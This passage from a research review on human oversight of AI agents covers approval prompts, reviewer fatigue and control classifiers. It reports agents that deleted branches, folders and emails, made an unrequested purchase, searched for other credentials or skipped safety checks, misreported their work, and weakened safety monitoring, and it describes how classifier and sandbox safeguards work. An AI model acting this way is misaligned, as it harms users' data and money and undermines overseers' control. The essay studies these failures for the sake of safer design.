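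The fall from 55 to 32.5 per cent between the short description and the log is much larger, and comes from giving people more information. But the median decision took about 22 seconds longer with the log, which would add 37 minutes to a day with 100 prompts. People also refused slightly more legitimate requests. A full account of each action is therefore practical only if the agent asks for approval of only a few.

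Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, so people had good reason to keep checking. Every descent in Olson and Sarter's study contained a conflict, and more than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day were excessive. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to normal work, and their detection rate was by far the lowest. The studies differ in too many ways to show that the rarity of dangerous commands caused this, but an interface that works well when half the requests are unsafe may do much worse when one in a thousand is.

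A clearer display can also make people more certain without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check an agent's finished work on the web. In their first study, participants could read a full log of the agent's steps but still missed small errors that spoiled the result. For one food order, the agent wrote in its log that it had put three items in the basket. The participant believed this, although the basket on the screen held only two.

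The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve people used it and the ordinary log to judge answers, half of which were wrong. They took an average of 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer with the new interface, compared with 271 with the log. But their overall accuracy was 77.1 per cent with the new interface and 72.9 per cent with the log, a difference of only two answers out of 48. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident with the new interface (4.82 out of 7) than with the log (3.64).

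Twelve people are too few to measure these effects precisely. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside each requirement contributed to the false confidence, because a tick reflected only the agent's own assessment. In an earlier study in the same series, people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. But a reasonable process can still contain a wrong step, just as a pilot can open the right page of the flight computer and miss a wrong number on it.

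Hossain and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by basing their consequence statements on a separate record of the agent's actions rather than on the agent's own account. That record can be incomplete too. When they tested the monitoring software on 120 unsafe actions, it missed seven and reported too little evidence to judge another six. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the experiment does not show whether they would have noticed a wrong one.

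## Reports of AI agents acting beyond what was asked

In the approval experiments, researchers chose a dangerous action and presented it to someone. Reports from ordinary use show what agents do outside a test and how people find out. They can't show how often agents take unrequested actions, since most cases are on record only because someone noticed and objected, and nobody counted the ones that went unnoticed.

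### Thirty episodes with coding agents

Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, reconstructed 30 episodes from bug reports on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Fourteen involved Claude Code, 12 involved OpenAI's Codex and four involved Google's Gemini CLI.

A search for terms about permissions, interruptions and destructive actions returned 1,161 reports. A script ranked them by how clearly they described a consequential action, an expected limit and an attempt to step in. Yan judged 90 of the highest-ranked reports and 16 from an earlier search. To qualify, a report had to show what the user wanted, what limit they expected, and a consequential event in which either the agent seemed to cross that limit or an attempt to stop or recover failed. One person did all the classification, and the last batch of reports before the search ended still contained new kinds of fault.

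For each episode, Yan compared the boundary that the user had relied on with the one that the software enforced.

| What went wrong | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The user could not see what a working control covered | 17 | A mode for screen sharing silently switched off a user's project permissions for three days |
| The user relied on a written instruction as if the software enforced it | 5 | A user asked to see a list before the agent deleted old notes, and it deleted thousands of current ones |
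| The user did not know that the agent or tool could do something | 5 | A background feature woke a display 42 times in one night |
| A control that the user understood correctly did not hold | 3 | An agent deleted a branch despite rules against it |

In the last example, a Gemini CLI user wrote deny rules to prevent the agent from ever deleting a git branch or running other dangerous commands. The program listed 14 rules as active, but the agent still deleted a local branch twice. Another programmer reproduced the fault and found that the program loaded the rules but did not apply them to shell commands. The user restored the branch from the copy on the server. Any work that existed only on the user's computer would have been much harder to recover.

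A Claude Code user kept safety rules in a project's subfolders and expected the agent to follow them whenever it worked there. The agent loaded those rules only when it opened a file with its dedicated reading tool, but in auto mode its instructions were to prefer shell commands. So it worked without the rules, and one of its commands wrote an invisible character into a text file. The corrupted file reached the shared project and the backups. The user noticed days later, when git stopped treating the file as text, and restoring it from a backup brought the corruption back.

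Another Claude Code user reported that the agent tried to move five project folders, failed because the destination was not empty, and then deleted the originals. The user had no backup and had expected that moving a folder would never lead to its deletion. Earlier in the same session, the agent had put files in the trash, where the user could have recovered them. The user's account is the only evidence for this episode.

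Yan concludes that making existing controls more reliable would not prevent most of these failures, because users also need to see what each control covers. That is reasonable advice, but the split between 17 and 3 depends on a fine distinction. In both the deny-rule case and the subfolder case, the agent used shell commands and the rules had no effect, so users would have seen little difference. Yan counts only the deny rules as broken, because the subfolder rules loaded as their designers intended.

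### Noticing and stopping

None of the 30 reports described the user noticing a problem before the action began. Nine users noticed during the action, five noticed afterwards but before it had further effects, and 16 noticed only after damage had occurred. The lack of early discoveries is partly due to how Yan chose the cases, since a user who spots and refuses a bad command usually has no crossed boundary to report.

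Airline crews also tended to discover a misunderstanding from what the aircraft did. But when an aircraft leaves its path, the crew can see or feel the change, often within minutes. A corrupted file may go unnoticed until someone opens it or another program rejects it.

Users tried to step in during at least 22 of the episodes. They contained the problem fully in six, partly in eight, and not at all in the other eight. One Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing, but then ran a command to reverse its changes without checking whether this would also erase unsaved work. Stopping a machine does not necessarily leave things in a safe state. At Nagoya, for example, disconnecting the autopilots left the stabiliser in the position the autopilots had moved it to.

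Recovering a session can also leave the user unsure what the agent has done. After an unexpected shutdown, one Codex user resumed a session and finished the work. Two restarts later, the newer conversation had disappeared and an old checkpoint was back, with a button marked "Continue". The user did not press it, because the agent might have repeated steps that already had real effects.

In three episodes, the software blocked something that the user had clearly authorised. Some Codex users had given the agent full access and told it never to ask for approval, but it refused to delete files when they told it to. A hidden setting for the task overrode the one on the screen. Because the users had turned approval requests off, they had no way to approve the deletion. These episodes are automation surprises too. Like many of the unwanted actions, they happened because users could not see which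 control was in effect.

### Objections in 20,574 coding sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found more ordinary problems in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects whose developers had made their chat logs public. A language model searched the logs for breakdowns, counting one only if the developer corrected the agent or objected. A second check removed almost half of the results as poorly supported, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93 per cent to be genuine.

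In 38 per cent of the breakdowns, the agent violated a limit the developer had stated. For example, one agent turned a small database change into a much larger piece of work. Agents misread the developer's intention in 27 per cent of breakdowns and misreported their own work in 23 per cent, often by claiming success too early. In 10 per cent, they went beyond the scope of the request, which Tang and colleagues call self-initiated overreach. These shares overlap because one breakdown could take several forms.

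Agents commonly overreached by treating a question as permission to change the code, or by using a narrow task as a reason to make wider changes. The 10 per cent does not cover every unrequested action, because destructive commands that the developer had forbidden could count as violations of a stated limit instead. That larger category also includes many less serious faults, such as asking for confirmation after the developer had said not to.

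In 90.5 per cent of breakdowns, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.4 per cent caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 breakdowns caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of these the agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority. One agent published a release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted work that the developer had not yet saved to it. Nine of the 11 affected the wider project or outside systems. Severity was the hardest thing for the model to classify, and its ratings matched the experts' in only 64 per cent of a test sample.

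Developers may have prevented worse damage by objecting in time. The logs showed a resolution for only 9 per cent of breakdowns. In 91 per cent of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3 per cent it corrected itself. The self-correction figure is low partly because mistakes that an agent fixed before anyone objected were not normally counted.

The problems also varied with where the agent worked. Agents that ran from the command line, where developers tend to delegate larger tasks, violated stated limits in 49 per cent of breakdowns, compared with 32 per cent for agents inside a code editor. Damage caused by command-line agents affected the wider project or outside systems in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent for editor agents. The two groups used different products for different work, so the comparison can't show that greater delegation caused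 the differences.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of breakdowns per developer message fell. Violated limits and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the remaining breakdowns, while the share of overreach fell. Because breakdowns became less frequent overall, the growing share does not necessarily mean that agents violated limits more often. The study measures only how often developers visibly objected in this collection of logs, so it cannot show how often agents acted without authority. Developers who never noticed an action, or quietly reversed it, left no objection to count.

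### Emails and files that students did not expect

General-purpose agents raise similar problems in everyday work. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students knew chatbots well but had little experience with agents. They worked with invented documents and a test email account, and rated each task on scales from 1 to 5.

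One task was to draft and send an email to a professor. Students' trust in the agent averaged 3.10 for this task, and their wish for it to ask before acting averaged 4.65. On the other four tasks, average trust ranged from 3.80 to 3.95, and the average wish to be asked ranged from 2.40 to 2.85. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking for confirmation, and 18 wanted a preview.

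In another task, students asked for a two-day schedule. The agent gave them one but also saved it as a file, and eight of the 20 students said this surprised them. One complained that the agent had "failed to mention" the file. The file did no harm, but it showed the students that the agent could change their folders without telling them.

Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction "delegation regret" and distinguish it from automation surprise. In their account, a surprised pilot is confused about what the automation did or why, whereas these students understood what the agent had done but wished it had asked first. The distinction is useful for the email but less so for the file, which was simply a surprise.

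The email is also a doubtful example of an agent exceeding its instructions, since the task was to send it. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send the message once it was written, but still expected a chance to review it. This is better evidence that people expect a final check before a message goes to someone else, even when they have asked an agent to send it.

In the task with the highest stakes, the agent had to identify the right version of an assignment to submit for a grade. Students felt little need for the agent to ask first, probably because it only named the file and they could check the answer before submitting. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want control most when an action is irreversible and visible to others. The email and assignment tasks differed in several other ways, so the study can't show which property mattered most.

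### An unrequested purchase and a deleted inbox

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classified 695 incidents from two public databases, which draw heavily on news reports. The most common of its 12 types of failure was an agent going beyond what the user thought they had delegated, which occurred in 261 incidents. This category covers more than agents taking the initiative. For example, it includes an image generator that lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional portrait. In 91 of the 261 incidents, the agent led the task and made decisions between the points where a person was involved.

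In a Washington Post article reprinted by the NZ Herald, the journalist Geoffrey Fowler describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent with its own web browser, bought eggs in 2025 when he had asked it only to find the cheapest dozen he could have delivered. He had logged it in to his grocery services so that it could search, without thinking about the credit cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but that site had a minimum order of $20, so it moved to another. Fowler left his computer, and a few minutes later he learned of the purchase from an alert in his credit card app.

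Operator reported the total as $19.68, but the charge was $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. OpenAI told Fowler that the agent should have asked for confirmation before buying and had fallen short of its safeguards. Fowler learned of the purchase from his card company, much as some flight crews learn of a wrong turn from a controller.

In February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw began deleting messages in bulk from the real inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, although she had told it to confirm before acting. She had been testing it on a practice inbox, where it had worked well for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer security, describes screenshots of her messages ordering it to stop. It carried on, and because she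 could not stop it from her phone, she had to run to the computer it was working on. Wang and colleagues put the loss at more than 200 emails.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake". Ahmed (2026) explains in the Fortune article *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that her real inbox was too large for the instruction that had worked in the trial. He also mentions "compaction effects". Compaction shortens a long conversation to fit within the amount of text a model can handle, and may omit an instruction. The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small inbox, but that trial could not reveal a fault that depended on the size of the real one.

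Even a working stop command may come too late. Wang and colleagues found 60 incidents in which someone could see a problem but had no real chance to prevent its effects, and the agent was leading the task in 54 of them. In one, a programming agent reportedly deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Incidents can also harm people who never used the agent. Another agent reportedly removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list while testing what the booking system allowed, and could not restore the person's place.

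### Why agents go beyond the request

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager to help, it makes an honest mistake, it is attacked through text it reads, or it pursues a goal of its own.

An overeager agent understands the user's goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching settings for other credentials that might work. Another failed a safety check before releasing software, then retried with an option that skipped the check. Both actions would have helped finish the task, so this kind of overreach is hard to recognise from the goal alone.

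An agent making an honest mistake has the facts wrong. For example, it may assume that a shared resource is its own. When one user wrote "cancel my job", the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although that job could have been someone else's.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested how such mistakes depend on what an agent's tools show. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel a named person's flight reservation, but two reservations match. Across 16 tasks like this, the researchers varied how the search presented the second match. Six of 36 older agents acted in more than half of their runs without finding out which match the user meant, even though the search listed both records. That number rose to 23 when the search showed one record and only stated that there were two.

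The newest Claude and GPT models in the study always opened the second record when the search results mentioned it, and then never went ahead with the action. But when the search returned one record with no sign of another, they acted in 93 to 100 per cent of runs. Better models can therefore avoid such mistakes, but they still depend on the tool to reveal the ambiguity.

Zhao and colleagues also gave 13 of the older agents an action they could undo. Twelve went ahead in at least some runs despite the sign of a second record, and 11 of those 12 told the user about it in at most half of those runs. An undo function is much less useful if the user doesn't know there may be something to undo.

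If the agent had lost the instruction to ask first, the inbox deletion does not fit well as either overeager help or a mistake about the facts. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Other unrequested actions come from the software around the model, so a more careful model would not prevent them. For example, one Codex user limited a schedule to 17 runs, but by the user's own count it started 116.

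Attacks can make an agent act against its user while appearing to follow instructions. Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which a request worded as routine administration led a financial company's agent to export 45,000 customer records. Anthropic said in March 2026 that it did not currently see models with goals of their own in practice. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's disclosure that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

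An agent's action often does not show why the agent took it. An agent that deletes a colleague's branch may have known whose it was and considered it clutter, or may have thought it belonged to the user. In 39 per cent of the cases of overreach that Tang and colleagues found, the agent had also misread what the developer wanted. They could not determine the cause of 27 per cent of all breakdowns, and in a test sample their two human reviewers agreed on the cause only 65 per cent of the time.

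## Rules for deciding whether to act, ask or wait

Before each action, an agent can go ahead, ask first, or leave things as they are. Eric Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, showed how to choose between these options using decision theory, which compares them by their average value over the possible outcomes. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that scanned a user's email and estimated how likely it was that the user wanted a meeting added to the calendar. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

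### Two thresholds

The rule needs a probability *p* that the user wants the action and a value between 0 and 1 for each outcome. These illustrative values are for an agent that could delete twelve remote branches:

| | User wants the deletion | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0.8 | 1 |
| Ask first | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The worst outcome is deleting a colleague's work, while leaving unwanted branches in place only causes clutter. In the table, asking has a penalty of 0.05 for the attention it takes, and the user is assumed to answer correctly.

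On average, deleting is worth *p*, and doing nothing is worth 0.8*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 − 0.2*p*. The two are equal when *p* is about 0.83. More generally, if an unwanted action loses *L* compared with doing nothing and a wanted action gains *B*, acting is better than doing nothing when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*)

Here *L* is 1 and *B* is 0.2. Asking is worth 0.95 whatever the user wants, so it is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 0.25 and better than deleting when *p* is below 0.95. So the agent should do nothing when *p* is below 0.25, ask when it is between 0.25 and 0.95, and delete without asking when it is above 0.95.

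If the user could easily restore the branches, an unwanted deletion might be worth 0.9 instead of 0. The agent should then ask only when the probability that the user wants the deletion is between 0.25 and 0.5. An undo function therefore reduces the number of questions as well as the damage.

Horvitz points out that the thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted action is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for acting. Someone in a hurry loses more if the program does nothing, which lowers the threshold. A program can also do less when it is unsure. If LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week. The branch-cleaning agent could similarly list the old branches without deleting any.

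### When the person misses the mistake

The range of *p* in which the agent should ask shrinks if the user sometimes approves a deletion they would not want. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions. At that rate, asking about the branches is never the best option, and the agent should delete them if *p* is above 0.83 and otherwise do nothing. With these values, asking can be the best option only if the user catches at least 30 per cent of unwanted deletions.

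Most permission prompts are about harmless actions, and the practical choice is usually between asking and going ahead. Suppose a share *q* of the proposed actions is harmful, each harmful action costs *H*, a reviewer catches a share *d* of them, and asking costs *c*. Going ahead costs *qH* on average. Asking costs *c* plus the harm that the reviewer misses, which is (1 − *d*)*qH*. Ignoring harmless actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses, asking is better only when

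*d* × *q* × *H* > *c*

Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful (*q* = 0.001) and asking carries a penalty of one unit (*c* = 1). Both numbers are illustrative, but the detection rates less than 1 come from Anthropic's study.

| Reviewer | Detection rate *d* | Harm above which asking is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 1,000 |
| Testers early in a session | 0.17 | About 5,900 |
| All testers | 0.136 | About 7,350 |
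| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 0.05 | 20,000 |

One unit is the burden of answering one prompt. If answering takes 16 seconds, as it did with the shortest prompts in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, then 7,350 units is about 33 hours of the user's time and 20,000 is about 90 hours. Losing a live database could easily be worse than losing that much time, but losing a file that the user can restore from a snapshot would not be.

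The result depends just as much on *q*. If a request is so vague that one in ten proposed actions is harmful, asking is worthwhile for any harm above about 74, even at the testers' low detection rate. It is therefore better for the agent to ask only where it is likely to be wrong than to ask about every action of a certain type.

The same reasoning counts against asking a person to approve everything an automatic check has already allowed. In Anthropic's study, testers caught only six of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the classifier would have let through. With the same *q* and *c*, the harm would have to exceed about 175,000 for this extra prompt to be worthwhile. Six is too few for a precise estimate, but the threshold would still be very high if the true number were several times larger.

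Wrongful refusals raise the threshold further. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study refused about 8 per cent of legitimate requests when they saw only a short description. If each such refusal caused a loss of five units, the threshold would rise from 7,350 to about 10,300.

### Why prompts need rationing

The formula treats each prompt separately, but an extra prompt can also make the person less careful with later ones. The testers' detection rate fell from about 17 to 5 per cent over roughly 50 prompts. If the fall was steady and fatigue caused all of it, each prompt lowered the rate by about 0.24 percentage points. Suppose 50 more prompts follow, each for an action with a one in a thousand chance of causing a harm of 10,000. One extra prompt at the start would add about 1.2 units of expected harm, more than the one unit of attention it takes directly. A prompt about a routine file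 edit may therefore do more harm than good, even if the user answers it correctly.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this effect with 125 possible actions by a coding agent, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a set capacity, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. At a capacity of 25 reviews, 57 per cent of the dangerous actions got through when every action was sent to the reviewer, and 42 per cent when only the riskiest 64 per cent were sent. At a capacity of 50, the best policy was to send 72 per cent of actions, which let through 22 per cent of the dangerous ones, compared with 39 per cent when every action was sent.

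As Turan acknowledges, these results follow from the assumption that reviewers tire, so they are not evidence about how real people behave. The simulation also starts with a perfect reviewer, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the beginning.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studies people who review pull requests written by coding agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65 per cent approved more over time and 35 per cent approved less. The effort reviewers put into their comments suggested that habituation, rather than better agents, explained the increase in approvals.

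An organisation can estimate its reviewers' detection rate by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many they catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes this method, which is similar to what Anthropic did with its testers. Planted errors also take up reviewers' attention, so an organisation would have to use them sparingly. It is also a warning sign if reviewers spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones.

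### Models of when to check

Some models schedule the checks on a long task before the task starts. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed one by watching eight people supervise agents that checked with them only at the end. When the result was wrong, people usually reviewed the steps from the beginning, corrected the first error they found, and waited while the agent redid every later step.

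The model estimates how long this would take for every possible schedule of checks. Its inputs are the chance that each step succeeds and the time it takes to confirm a result, inspect a step and redo one. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the shortest expected total time. In one five-step example, the second step has a 70 per cent chance of success, the third 90 per cent and the last two 85 per cent each. Once the first step has passed, the model schedules checks after the second and third, then lets the last two run without a check between them.

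Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people supervising a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 13.5 per cent less time with the model's checks than with a single check at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred the extra checks. The extra checks saved about 29 per cent of the time when the error came early and 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5 per cent slower when it came late.

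Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, leaving only one in which checking could only waste time. The alternative was also easy to beat, because nobody tried checking at regular intervals or after every step. The model counts only the user's time and assumes that checks are accurate, but participants missed an error in five of the 40 trials with the original eight people. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions require checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

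A question about what the user wants calls for a different calculation. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had an agent estimate how much an answer would improve its decision:

value of a question = average value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

The agent asks only if the value of a question exceeds the penalty for asking it. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the user wants the remote branches deleted. With the values in the earlier table, the agent's best option without asking is to do nothing, which is worth 0.88. A correct answer would lead to an outcome worth 1, so the question is worth 0.12, which is more than the penalty of 0.05. A question about how to sort the list of branches would be worth nothing if the answer could not change which branches the agent deletes.

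Dong and colleagues tested this on animal guessing, medical diagnosis, flight recommendation and online shopping tasks, without human users. The method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one set of tests on the guessing and diagnosis tasks, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while never asking scored zero. The method also applies the same penalty to every question, although a person's tenth interruption may well be more of a burden than the first.

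*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether agents ask about the right things. Each task is an optimisation problem with some facts missing, and only a simulated person can supply them. A program can solve the problem exactly, so it can calculate how much each missing fact could affect the best plan. Some don't affect it at all, so asking about them wastes the person's time.

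An agent can often find the answer without asking anyone. Zhao and colleagues propose a "look-or-ask" standard, which requires that for every assumption behind an action, the agent has seen evidence that the assumption holds, the user has settled the question, or the agent tells the user about the assumption while they can still undo the action. The branch-cleaning agent should therefore look up who owns the branches before asking the user. This standard doesn't require estimates of how likely or how bad each outcome is, but it does require tools that show the relevant facts.

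### The rules in deployed products

Current coding agents mostly sort actions by type or location instead of calculating a value for each one. Claude Code does this in auto mode, and OpenAI's Codex does something similar with Auto-review. Codex runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment where by default it can edit files in certain folders and run local commands but can't reach the network. A separate agent reviews actions that need to go outside the sandbox.

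| Action | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Read or search files | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Edit files in the project | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Run a command | Classifier reviews it, unless a narrow allow rule covers it | Goes ahead inside the sandbox |
| Reach an unfamiliar website | Classifier reviews it | Reviewing agent decides |
| Send secrets or private code outside | Classifier should never approve it | Reviewing agent should block it |

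Anthropic lets project edits go ahead because users can review them afterwards through version control. The classifier blocks actions by default if they cause irreversible loss, weaken security, send data to places the user has not specified, or change shared resources that the agent did not create. It also blocks actions on a target the agent has guessed. Anthropic says the classifier receives a list of the changes before a command that could discard unsaved work, so it can check whether any work would be lost.

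Anthropic says a developer's exception can override an organisation's "soft" block, but nothing can override an administrator's deny rule, which stops the action before it reaches the classifier. To send private data outside, a user must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex always needs approval to use an app's tool if the tool is labelled as destructive. This protection depends on the developer labelling the tool correctly. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's requests to control an app through the screen go straight to the user. For its own staff, OpenAI allows expected network destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This resembles Horvitz's three ranges, but uses lists of destinations instead of probabilities.

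These rules greatly reduce the number of prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three, whereas manual approval would have produced 720 prompts.

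A sandbox limits how far damage can spread but does not establish what the user wanted. An agent can delete the wrong file in a project folder without leaving the sandbox, so the reviewing agent will never review the action. In tests on invented cases, the reviewing agent denied 90.3 per cent of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. Codex's check did much worse on Yang and colleagues' tasks, where the user's request often did not state the limit.

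Claude Code's classifier does not treat a user's goal as authorisation for every step towards it. It treats "Can we fix this?" as a question, and does not extend approval of one action to similar ones later.

This principle is difficult to apply reliably. The 17 per cent miss rate that Anthropic reported on 52 real overeager actions came from a two-stage check. The first stage, a quick filter that errs towards blocking, missed only 6.6 per cent of the overeager actions on its own, but it also blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary ones. The second stage, which examines whatever the first has blocked, cut wrongful blocks to 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions but let more overeager ones through. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the extra misses do, as in the formula.

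An agent can also apply the principle itself. Zhao and colleagues instructed agents to do only what the user's words authorised. In tasks where search results included a note about a second matching record but did not show it, the instruction cut the share of runs in which 36 older agents acted from 54 per cent to 9 per cent. But it also made most of the agents much less likely to act when only one record matched and acting was correct.

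### An urgent problem with nobody available

Suppose an agent finds its user's password on a public website at three in the morning, while the user is asleep. Asking has the same immediate effect as doing nothing, so the agent must choose between acting and waiting. Disabling the password might prevent a loss of 50 if the user would want it disabled, and otherwise cause a loss of 10 by stopping a minor service until morning. The agent should then act if it is more than 10 / (10 + 50), or about 17 per cent, sure that the user would want it to. Suppose instead that the agent would have to delete old backups to keep a full disk from stopping the service, and that a mistake might cause a loss of 1,000. With the same benefit of 50, it should act only if it is more than 95 per cent sure.

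Urgency increases the harm from waiting, but it does not make a wrong action less harmful. The agent could often take a less drastic step, such as pausing a job that is filling the disk.

Existing products usually wait. When nobody answered LookOut's question, it did nothing. According to Anthropic, when an unattended run starts in Claude Code's manual mode, the program denies any action that needs approval unless the user has arranged for approval in advance. In auto mode, it also denies an action if the server reviewing that action returns no verdict. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code normally returns the decision to the user, but if the run is unattended, it ends the run.

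Waiting is a sensible default when a delay would do little harm, but it could leave the leaked password active until morning. The user can prepare by authorising a narrow response, such as disabling that password and sending a notification. The trigger should be something the program can verify, because an attacker could put a false warning on a web page for the agent to read. The F-16's ground-collision system is similarly limited, responding to one measured danger with one brief manoeuvre.

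### Harmless steps with a forbidden result

A rule applied to one action at a time can fail when the danger comes from a combination of actions. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, reading the invoices, creating a file and emailing the auditor would each fall below the risk threshold for asking, yet together they send the auditor the full records.

Hossain and colleagues' monitor detects this by recording where each file came from. A new file inherits the history of everything the agent used to make it. If that history includes full invoice records, the monitor treats the file as sensitive even when the agent has renamed or rearranged it. Before the agent sends the file, the monitor compares this history with the user's instructions and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". When the program blocked actions marked "violation" or "unknown", the share of tests in which one agent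 completed a forbidden action fell from 43.3 to 5 per cent, though the blocking interfered slightly with legitimate work.

The method is deliberately cautious. It treats a file made partly from private records as sensitive even if the file contains no private data, so a harmless total could trigger a prompt.

Claude Code's classifier treats a chain of commands as one action, and if the agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier examines what the program does. But it receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not their results. Anthropic leaves the results out because they could contain text designed to mislead the classifier. As a result, the classifier may not be able to tell where the agent found a name or what a file contains.

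A similar gap appears when one agent passes work to another, because the second agent receives the instruction as if it came from the user. A step that the user never authorised can then look like a direct request. Anthropic therefore has the classifier review the instruction before the second agent starts, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user asked for. When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews all its actions, but by then the classifier can only add a warning to the results.

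## Where the comparison fails: agents that learn and act across sessions

A pilot who learns in March that the autothrottle stops moving the levers at 64 knots can expect it to do the same in April. Studies of cockpit automation depend on that stability and on several other conditions that manufacturers, airlines and regulators work to maintain, but AI agents meet few of these conditions.

| Assumption | Airliners | AI agents |
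|---|---|---|
| People can list the modes | About 25 on a typical airliner in 2004 | The documentation lists permission modes, but not everything an agent might do in them |
| Behaviour stays the same between uses | Yes, until someone changes the software or equipment | A new model, instruction or saved note can change it overnight |
| Operators hear about changes and train for them | Usually | Companies announce some changes, and users need no training |
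| Operators are selected and qualified | Licences, training on the aircraft type and regular checks | Anyone with an account |
| Tests predict behaviour in service | An aircraft cannot recognise a test flight | A model may suspect that it is in a test |
| An episode ends at landing | Approvals for one flight do not carry over to the next | Rules, notes and schedules can outlast a session |

Aviation sometimes breaks these assumptions too. The airline in Sarter and Woods' first survey used three versions of its flight software at once. Lion Air's pilots did not know that MCAS existed, and an incomplete log entry let a fault carry over to the next flight. These were lapses in aviation, but an agent's user works under similar conditions every day.

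### A list of modes but not of behaviour

Pilots can look up what each cockpit mode does. The rules may be hard to apply under pressure, but they are definite enough that the team from NASA and Rockwell Collins was able to search a flight guidance system for hidden modes. Engineers could search an agent's permission system in much the same way, because it also consists largely of fixed rules.

An AI agent does not follow a fixed rulebook. It might respond to a request to fix failing tests by repairing the program in one session and rewriting the tests in another, even in the same permission mode. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that nobody can list all of an agent's possible actions and failures, because developers design agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions. Testing agents over many steps also costs much more than testing single answers.

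A user can therefore know which mode an agent is in without knowing what it will do next. Understanding the modes better would have prevented many of the surprises that Sarter and Woods recorded, but for an agent's user it would mainly prevent surprises about what needs approval. Firm limits on what the agent can do are more useful, because they hold even when the user predicts its behaviour wrongly.

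### Learning from what people do

The Nest, a thermostat released in 2011, works out a heating schedule from its owner's adjustments and its sensors. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people about living with a Nest, and ten of them also kept a diary for three weeks.

Participants in Yang and Newman's study liked the Nest thermostat overall, but found its learning less useful and less intuitive than they had expected. The device could detect what they did but not why. Someone who turns up the heating on a Tuesday for a visiting grandparent, for example, may not want a warmer house every Tuesday. Participants also had trouble understanding how the Nest worked, and some found ways around its shortcomings. Yang and Newman proposed letting people flag exceptions so that the device would not treat unusual behaviour as routine.

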